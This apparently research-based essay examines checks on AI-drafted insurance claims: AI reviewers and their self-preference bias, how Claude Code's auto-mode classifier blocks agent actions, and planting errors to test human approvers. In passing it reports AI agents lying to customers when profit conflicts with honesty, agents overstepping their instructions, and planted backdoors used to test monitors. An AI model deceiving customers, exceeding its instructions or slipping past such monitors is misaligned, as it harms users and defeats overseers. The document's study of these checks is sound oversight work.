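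| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

When the reviewer could choose, it used either no lookups or all nine in 96 percent of its 120 reviews. In the prompt, a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking everything took 27 minutes and saved time on average when the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5 percent. When told that 2 percent of drafts contained an error, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5 percent it checked every line in 54 percent of reviews, and at 10 percent or more it always did.

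The reviewer relied on the losses stated in its prompt, so choosing which losses to count is an important design decision. If the prompt had counted a missed error as one lost hour, because the user would lose no more than that, a full check would have been worthwhile only when the chance of an error was above 45 percent. A prompt that counted only the claimant's losses would give the reviewer no reason to look for overstatements.

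Warning the reviewer about unverified claims was a poor substitute for checking the evidence. In one condition, the prompt understated the error rate but also instructed the reviewer to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Across this and two related conditions, the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error in 20 reviews and corrected the error every time. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which it had never opened such a line.

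The insurer's software should therefore require and log a lookup for every amount, instead of letting the reviewer decide how hard to work. Lijo tested only one model, on planted errors, so the detection rates may not carry over to receipts and worn furniture. Review can also be expensive. Having a smaller model draft briefs and Sonnet 5.5 review them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet 5.5 write them alone, and neither method let an error through.

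### Reviewers that favour similar models

The AI that reviews a claim may be the same model that drafted it, or a model from the same developer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

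The judges didn't know who had written each answer, so hiding the drafter's name wouldn't solve the problem. Showing the names reduced the gap slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the list of scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges disagreed in a consistent direction, but doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the results don't show which rankings were right.

It is less certain that models favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older, downloadable models, and no model judged its own answers. Judges favored answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Much of this preference correlated with how predictable the judge found the text. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of comparisons.

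Other tests gave different results. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two judges slightly preferred output from their own model family, while a third preferred output from other families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable family preference for any of the three model families it tested.

These studies measured which answer a judge preferred, not whether it noticed a wrong price. Using a reviewer from another developer is still a sensible precaution where it is easy to arrange. Asking the reviewer a narrow question also helps. "What price does this receipt show?" leaves less room for a preference about style than "Is this a good claim?"

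### A model that leaves the price blank

The first chance to stop the sofa's $1,500 price comes when the model writes the draft. If the sofa's age is missing, the model can leave the amount blank and prompt the claimant for the age. If she answers that the sofa was new, the model can write "claimant states new; no receipt" instead of presenting her answer as fact, so the insurer can see the basis for the price.

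Instructions can make a model more likely to decline, as Köbis and colleagues found when they added an outright ban on misreporting to users' requests. But a designer can't assume that a newer model will follow the evidence when the user wants something else, as Gunsilius and colleagues found when they asked agents for a compelling result.

The business that supplies the model may also gain from a false statement. An insurer's assistant could tell the claimant that her policy excludes the rug when it doesn't. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) says earlier research has repeatedly found that AI agents in markets become less honest when honesty and profit conflict. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models in more than 18,000 conversations where the company profits by denying customers what they are owed or charging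 them what they don't owe. The test first verifies that the model can give the correct answer, which separates a lie from a mistake. An insurer could do the same by asking its assistant what the policy covers before putting it in a conversation where a false answer would save the insurer money.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automatic classifier, combines fixed rules with an AI reviewer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how it handles each action the agent proposes:

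1. The software first applies any rules that the user or her organisation has written to allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project usually go ahead without review.
3. The classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user.

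The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion from cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outsiders and releasing software to customers.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. She can also open a list of blocked actions and approve one. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

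A quick first filter lets most harmless actions through, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions it flags. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by agents used by its staff. Adding the longer reasoning cut this to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 percent in a small set of real cases where an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

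Results from real use are encouraging. In flagged auto mode sessions, the rate of serious unrequested harm was lower at every level of severity Anthropic tested. Inside the company, auto mode stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. In another session, it stopped commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

Auto mode interferes with some ordinary work. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an agent completed 92.4 percent of harmless tasks without it and 89.0 percent with it.

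### When the user asks for the error

Auto mode mainly protects the user from an agent that exceeds her instructions. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, her message can override many blocks if it "directly and specifically describes the exact action". A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. When Sharma and colleagues put the instruction for each test action in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action.

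That is a reasonable policy for a developer's own branch, but applying it to the insurance claim would let the overstatement through. "Get me as much as you can" might not authorise a false price, but "put the sofa down at $1,500" clearly does. Having to be that explicit may deter some people, as it did in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, but it won't stop someone willing to type a false price.

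The real-use comparison has the same gap because it excluded harm that users had explicitly requested. The classifier also doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project, so a developer can usually have the agent disable a failing test without triggering a review.

Some of auto mode's rules apply even when the user explicitly requests the action. By default, these "hard deny" rules cover sending code or secrets outside the trusted environment. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode, run the command herself, or replace the built-in hard denials in her own settings. She can't remove rules that her organisation supplies. An organisation can also block an action in every mode, before it reaches the classifier.

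Whether people can override a rule matters as much as its wording. According to Anthropic, a developer can override one of her organisation's softer rules by adding an exception. An insurer would have the same problem if it let claimants add exceptions to "no price without evidence".

The check on the claim needs a standard that protects the insurer and the other policyholders who pay for its losses. The policy's terms and the receipts provide one. The check tests whether the evidence supports the price, which doesn't depend on whether the claimant wanted that price. The insurer has to control the rule, because if the claimant can switch it off, she is again the only check on her own draft.

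### False alarms and the claimant's right to claim

Even a small rate of false alarms adds up over a long list. If a check wrongly stops 2 percent of sound items, and the mistakes are independent, a claim with 40 sound items has a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of having at least one stopped. A coding agent often recovers from a mistaken block by trying another command, but a claimant may have to search a wet house for a receipt that the burst pipe destroyed.

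The automated check should send a doubtful item to an adjuster rather than delete it. It should also accept bank statements, old photographs or a seller's message as evidence. This makes the check slower and easier to fool, but requiring receipts would mostly hurt people who paid cash or kept poor records.

A claimant could also fairly complain that these checks are paternalistic. She decides whether to make a claim, and she may sincerely think her sofa is a valuable antique. The software can let her submit "claimant's estimate: $1,500, no supporting evidence" and argue for it, but it shouldn't present her estimate as a verified price. For errors that can harm only her, such as leaving out a rug, it should warn her and then do as she asks.

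### Privacy and laxer tools

A person or program that checks evidence may also see private information unrelated to the claim. A receipt for a television may also list medicine, and photographs of a flooded bedroom show more than the furniture. The claimant's device could extract the item, price and date from the receipt and send only those. But then the insurer couldn't tell whether the device had read the receipt correctly, so it would need to see the originals for a sample of claims.

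Auto mode involves a similar trade-off, though for security rather than privacy. The classifier never receives the output of commands, so hostile text in a file can't influence it directly. But without that output, when the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

A strict check can also drive people to another tool. Employers can stop their staff from turning off Claude Code's permission checks, but an insurer can't control which assistant a claimant uses at home.

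The insurer can apply the same evidence rule to every claim, whichever tool wrote the draft. A lax assistant would then do little for the claimant, because the insurer would stop the $1,500 sofa claim even if the assistant let it through. She could still alter a receipt, but not a record that the shop sends directly to the insurer.

### The developer's own interest

A developer chooses how strict a check is, and setting it at the right level may lose them customers, because users notice false alarms but may never hear about an error that harmed someone else.

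If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, Anthropic's two-stage figures imply that, over 100,000 actions, the quick filter alone would block about 8,490 harmless actions and miss about 7 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage would reduce the false alarms to about 400 but raise the misses to 17. Using the quick filter alone would therefore cause roughly 780 extra interruptions for each additional dangerous action it stops.

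If an interruption costs a user $1, the stricter setting is worthwhile when a dangerous action does more than about $780 of damage. But if nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, a developer who counts only its users' losses will prefer the laxer setting until the damage exceeds $7,800. These amounts are rough because the one-in-1,000 rate is invented and the miss rates come from only 52 real cases, but the tenfold difference comes from ignoring the harm to others.

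Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier that reviews it, and has a commercial reason to keep interruptions low. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more code changes for review, although people who adopted it may already have been more productive. Anthropic also has reasons to be careful, since an agent that destroyed a customer's database would hurt its business. Those reasons are weaker when the result pleases the customer but harms someone else.

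A company that sells claims software to householders would benefit from setting high default values, because its users will compare payouts. An insurer that supplies the software has the opposite incentive. Lowering the default value of a used sofa from $250 to $150 would save it $100 on each sofa claimed, and it could call the change a stricter check. The appraisers' panel that settles disputes could set the defaults instead, since its members earn the same fee whichever figure they choose.

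## Testing an approval step with planted errors

An insurer that blocks unsupported prices will still show the claimant some doubtful amounts, and it has to decide how far to rely on her to correct them. It can plant errors in claimants' drafts to find out how reliably claimants correct them.

### What ordinary records can't show

A reviewer can approve the right percentage of outputs without catching the flawed ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts are flawed. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97 percent. A reviewer who rejects 30 drafts at random also approves 97 percent, but lets through about 29 of the flawed ones.

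Review times can show that a review was inadequate, as they did at Cigna, but not that it was careful. A claimant who keeps her draft open for half an hour may be doing something else, or may be searching hard for missing items without questioning the price of the sofa. A signed statement is even weaker evidence. In Van Dijk and colleagues' tax experiment, asking people to confirm their figures helped only when the error was costing them money.

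Kasneci and Kasneci list review time, override rates and the detection rate for planted errors as signs of whether human oversight is real. Only the detection rate measures the reviewer's decisions against a known right answer.

### How to run the test

For the insurance claim, the test could work like this:

1. The insurer picks an item whose value it already knows from a shop's records, such as a television worth $600.
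2. It prepares one draft that prices the television at $900 and another that prices it at $300.
3. The software gives each claimant one version at random. Some claimants get the correct price, for comparison.
4. When the claimant approves, the software puts back the correct price, keeps her other edits and asks her to approve the new total.
5. The insurer compares how often claimants corrected the high price and the low one.

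The two errors have to be equally easy to notice as well as equal in size. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. Using the same television in both drafts largely prevents one error from being easier to notice than the other, and reviewers with no stake in the outcome can check this by reviewing both drafts first.

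The insurer also needs a strict definition of a caught error. A claimant who raises every price on her list will also raise the television's price of $300, but she hasn't found a mistake. The insurer should count the error as caught only if she brings the price close to the correct $600, and should record how often claimants change prices that were already right.

If an automated check runs before the claimant sees the draft, the insurer should measure both stages. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. Suppose the insurer plants 100 inflated prices, the automated check stops 80, and claimants correct 3 of the remaining 20. The two stages together miss 17 percent of the inflated prices, but claimants miss 85 percent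 of those that reach them.

The insurer should repeat the test whenever the workload grows. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 airport security officers examined X-rays of bags for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate held steady at low and average workloads, but at high workloads they sped up and missed more as the session went on. An approver who catches the planted errors in a list of ten items may therefore miss more of them in a list of 80, and the same may happen to one who is tested on five permission prompts but gets 200 in a day.

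### A worked example

Suppose 200 claimants each receive one planted error, 100 in each direction. They correct 15 of the favourable errors and 60 of the unfavourable ones. For a detection rate p measured on n errors, the approximate 95 percent range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives a detection rate of 8 to 22 percent for favourable errors and 50 to 70 percent for unfavourable ones. The gap is 45 percentage points, with a range of about 33 to 57, so chance alone is very unlikely to have produced it. Pooling the results would give a single detection rate of 37.5 percent and hide the gap.

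The software chose each claimant's version at random and the errors were equally easy to notice, so the insurer can conclude that the direction of the error affected how claimants reviewed their drafts. Some of the 85 people may have liked the total and stopped reading, so the insurer can't conclude that they were all dishonest. Claimants also missed 40 of the errors that would have cost them $300 each, which suggests that many of them weren't checking carefully.

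The insurer needs another check whatever the claimants' motives. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error in the claimant's favour and claimants catch 15 percent of those errors, 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5 percent of all drafts still pass with one. If each error costs the insurer $300, the 100 errors in 1,000 drafts would cost it $30,000, and the claimants' review would save $4,500 of that.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

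Airports have long tested their security screeners this way. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the item was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

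*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses nearly 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected items also did better in the covert tests. But on average, screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the projections. The projections were therefore more useful for ranking screeners than for predicting how many real items they would find.

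Projection is also meant to make threats seem less rare. People are more likely to miss something they rarely see, a problem known as the low-prevalence effect. The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 publications and finds that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, although their ability to recognise one doesn't reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, possibly because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. The size of the shift is uncertain, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

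Giving feedback only on planted targets seems to have the opposite effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of displays. Mixing in 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find the T in the ordinary displays without causing more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the added displays worked by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

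However, when students had to look for either a T or an O and the planted displays contained only one of these letters, they got no better at finding the other. An insurer that plants only wrong prices might therefore make claimants more alert to wrong prices but no more likely to notice a missing rug.

Other results are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that after such a burst, airport screeners stayed more alert for a while even when threats were rare again. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having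 two people screen each case.

### Why the claimant is not like a screener

An airport screener gains nothing when a bomb gets through. She may have to retrain if she misses too many projected test images, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results. So it is in her interest to report every suspicious item, whether planted or real.

The claimant would prefer to report only the planted errors, because correcting a real overstatement costs her $300, while the software would remove a planted one even if she didn't report it. Telling her immediately that an error was planted, as airports do with their screeners, would help her learn to recognise the tests.

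Rewards can improve a search for rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though a target's frequency mattered more than its reward. A $20 bonus might motivate a hired reviewer, but it wouldn't persuade a claimant to give up $300 unless she cared about more than money.

The insurer could instead penalise anyone who leaves a planted overstatement in place. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain a real overstatement and another 5 percent contain a planted one. A third of the overstatements that claimants see would then be planted. In the earlier model, the penalty would deter claimants as much as an audit probability of one in three. But the insurer would be punishing customers for an error it had written into their claims. It should use the results to judge the approval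 step, and leave penalties to audits of real errors.

### When the test misleads

An insurer would learn very little by planting a sofa priced at $90,000, because almost anyone would notice it. Airports have a milder version of this problem, because some of the weapons projected into X-ray images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 projected images, with and without the planted item. The screeners found an item more easily when it lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag or tray, as it did in about one image in six. The researchers estimate that fixing this would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The insurer can avoid obvious fakes by copying errors that auditors have found in real drafts.

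A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the insurer planted only 20 errors in each direction and claimants caught 3 and 12, the detection rates would still be 15 and 60 percent. But the 95 percent ranges, calculated with a method suited to small samples, would be about 5 to 36 percent and 39 to 78 percent. Testing the same few people repeatedly doesn't solve this, because showing 100 errors to five developers mostly measures how well those five catch errors.

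Judging an individual takes even more data. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners needed about 100 projections each, as long as the images were hard enough. Reaching the minimum reliability recommended for decisions that affect a person's job took 214 on average. Most people file far too few insurance claims for that, so the insurer can test its approval step but not the honesty of a particular customer.

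People may also check more carefully when they know about the test. Screeners know that the system monitors them, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated. The extra care is welcome if the tests continue indefinitely, but if the insurer announces a single week of testing, it will learn only how claimants behave that week.

The most serious problem is that an approver may report favourable errors only when she suspects a test. To detect this, the insurer can audit a random sample of real claims and compare each one with its saved draft. Suppose the drafts of 500 audited claims contained 50 favourable errors. If claimants caught 60 percent of favourable errors in the test, about 20 of the 50 should remain in the claims they approved. If auditors find that 43 remain, claimants corrected only 14 percent of the real errors, and the insurer should trust the audit's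 figure over the test's. This comparison assumes that the auditors find every error and that the real errors are about as noticeable as the planted ones.

### Consent and errors that escape

An employer can tell its reviewers that it will sometimes plant errors, without saying when. All the screeners in the 2023 field study by Buser and colleagues gave informed consent beforehand. A householder claiming for a flooded living room is not employed as a reviewer, and altering her claim without her knowledge would be deceptive. When customers buy a policy, the insurer should ask whether they agree to occasional tests, and refusing should not affect their price or any later claim.

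People who agree to take part may be more honest or more careful than those who refuse, so their results may make the approval step look more effective than it is. The insurer could instead pay volunteers to file invented claims and let them keep 2 percent of whatever they claim, so that a $300 overstatement would earn them $6. But as in Fonseca and Grimshaw's tax experiment, the small stakes and invented case would make the test less realistic.

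A planted error can harm the claimant if it reaches the claims department. If the price is too high, an auditor could accuse her of inflating it, even though the insurer changed it. If the price is too low, she loses $300. The software should therefore store the correct price separately and send that one, whatever the test screen shows. A second program should check every outgoing claim against the list of planted errors. The developer should also keep test drafts out of any data it uses to train the next model.

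Airports take similar precautions. In the field study, staff screened every bag with a projected item a second time. The aviation authorities allowed the study on the condition that the researchers monitor detection regularly and stop at once if the study endangered security. An insurer could adopt the same rule and suspend testing if a single planted error escapes. A company that plants a backdoor in a code change should do so in an isolated copy that can't reach customers.

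### A record for an outside assessor

The results should go to an assessor outside the company, because an insurer that wants to save money on audits has a reason to prefer an easy test. The assessor needs the underlying log as well as the summary, and should choose which real claims to audit. For AI-generated work, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests also recording what kind of human review each output received, how much AI helped with that review, how serious any later defects were and how long they took to surface.

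A short record for the burst-pipe claims could look like this. The insurer should fill in the last row before running the test, so that it can't choose a pass mark to fit the result.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Error tested | AI overprices a used item |
| Who gains and who loses | Claimant gains; insurer and other policyholders lose |
| Test | 200 customers who had agreed to tests, one planted $300 error each, half in each direction |
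| Favourable errors caught | 15 of 100 (8–22%) |
| Unfavourable errors caught | 60 of 100 (50–70%) |
| Audit of real claims | 500 chosen at random; 50 drafts contained a favourable error, and 43 of those errors remained after approval |
| Planted errors that escaped | None |
| If claimants catch fewer than half of the favourable errors | The head of claims stops counting approval as a check on prices, sends unsupported prices to an adjuster and orders a new test within three months |

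The approval step fails in this example. The audit supports that result, because claimants corrected 14 percent of the favourable errors in their real drafts and 15 percent of the planted ones.
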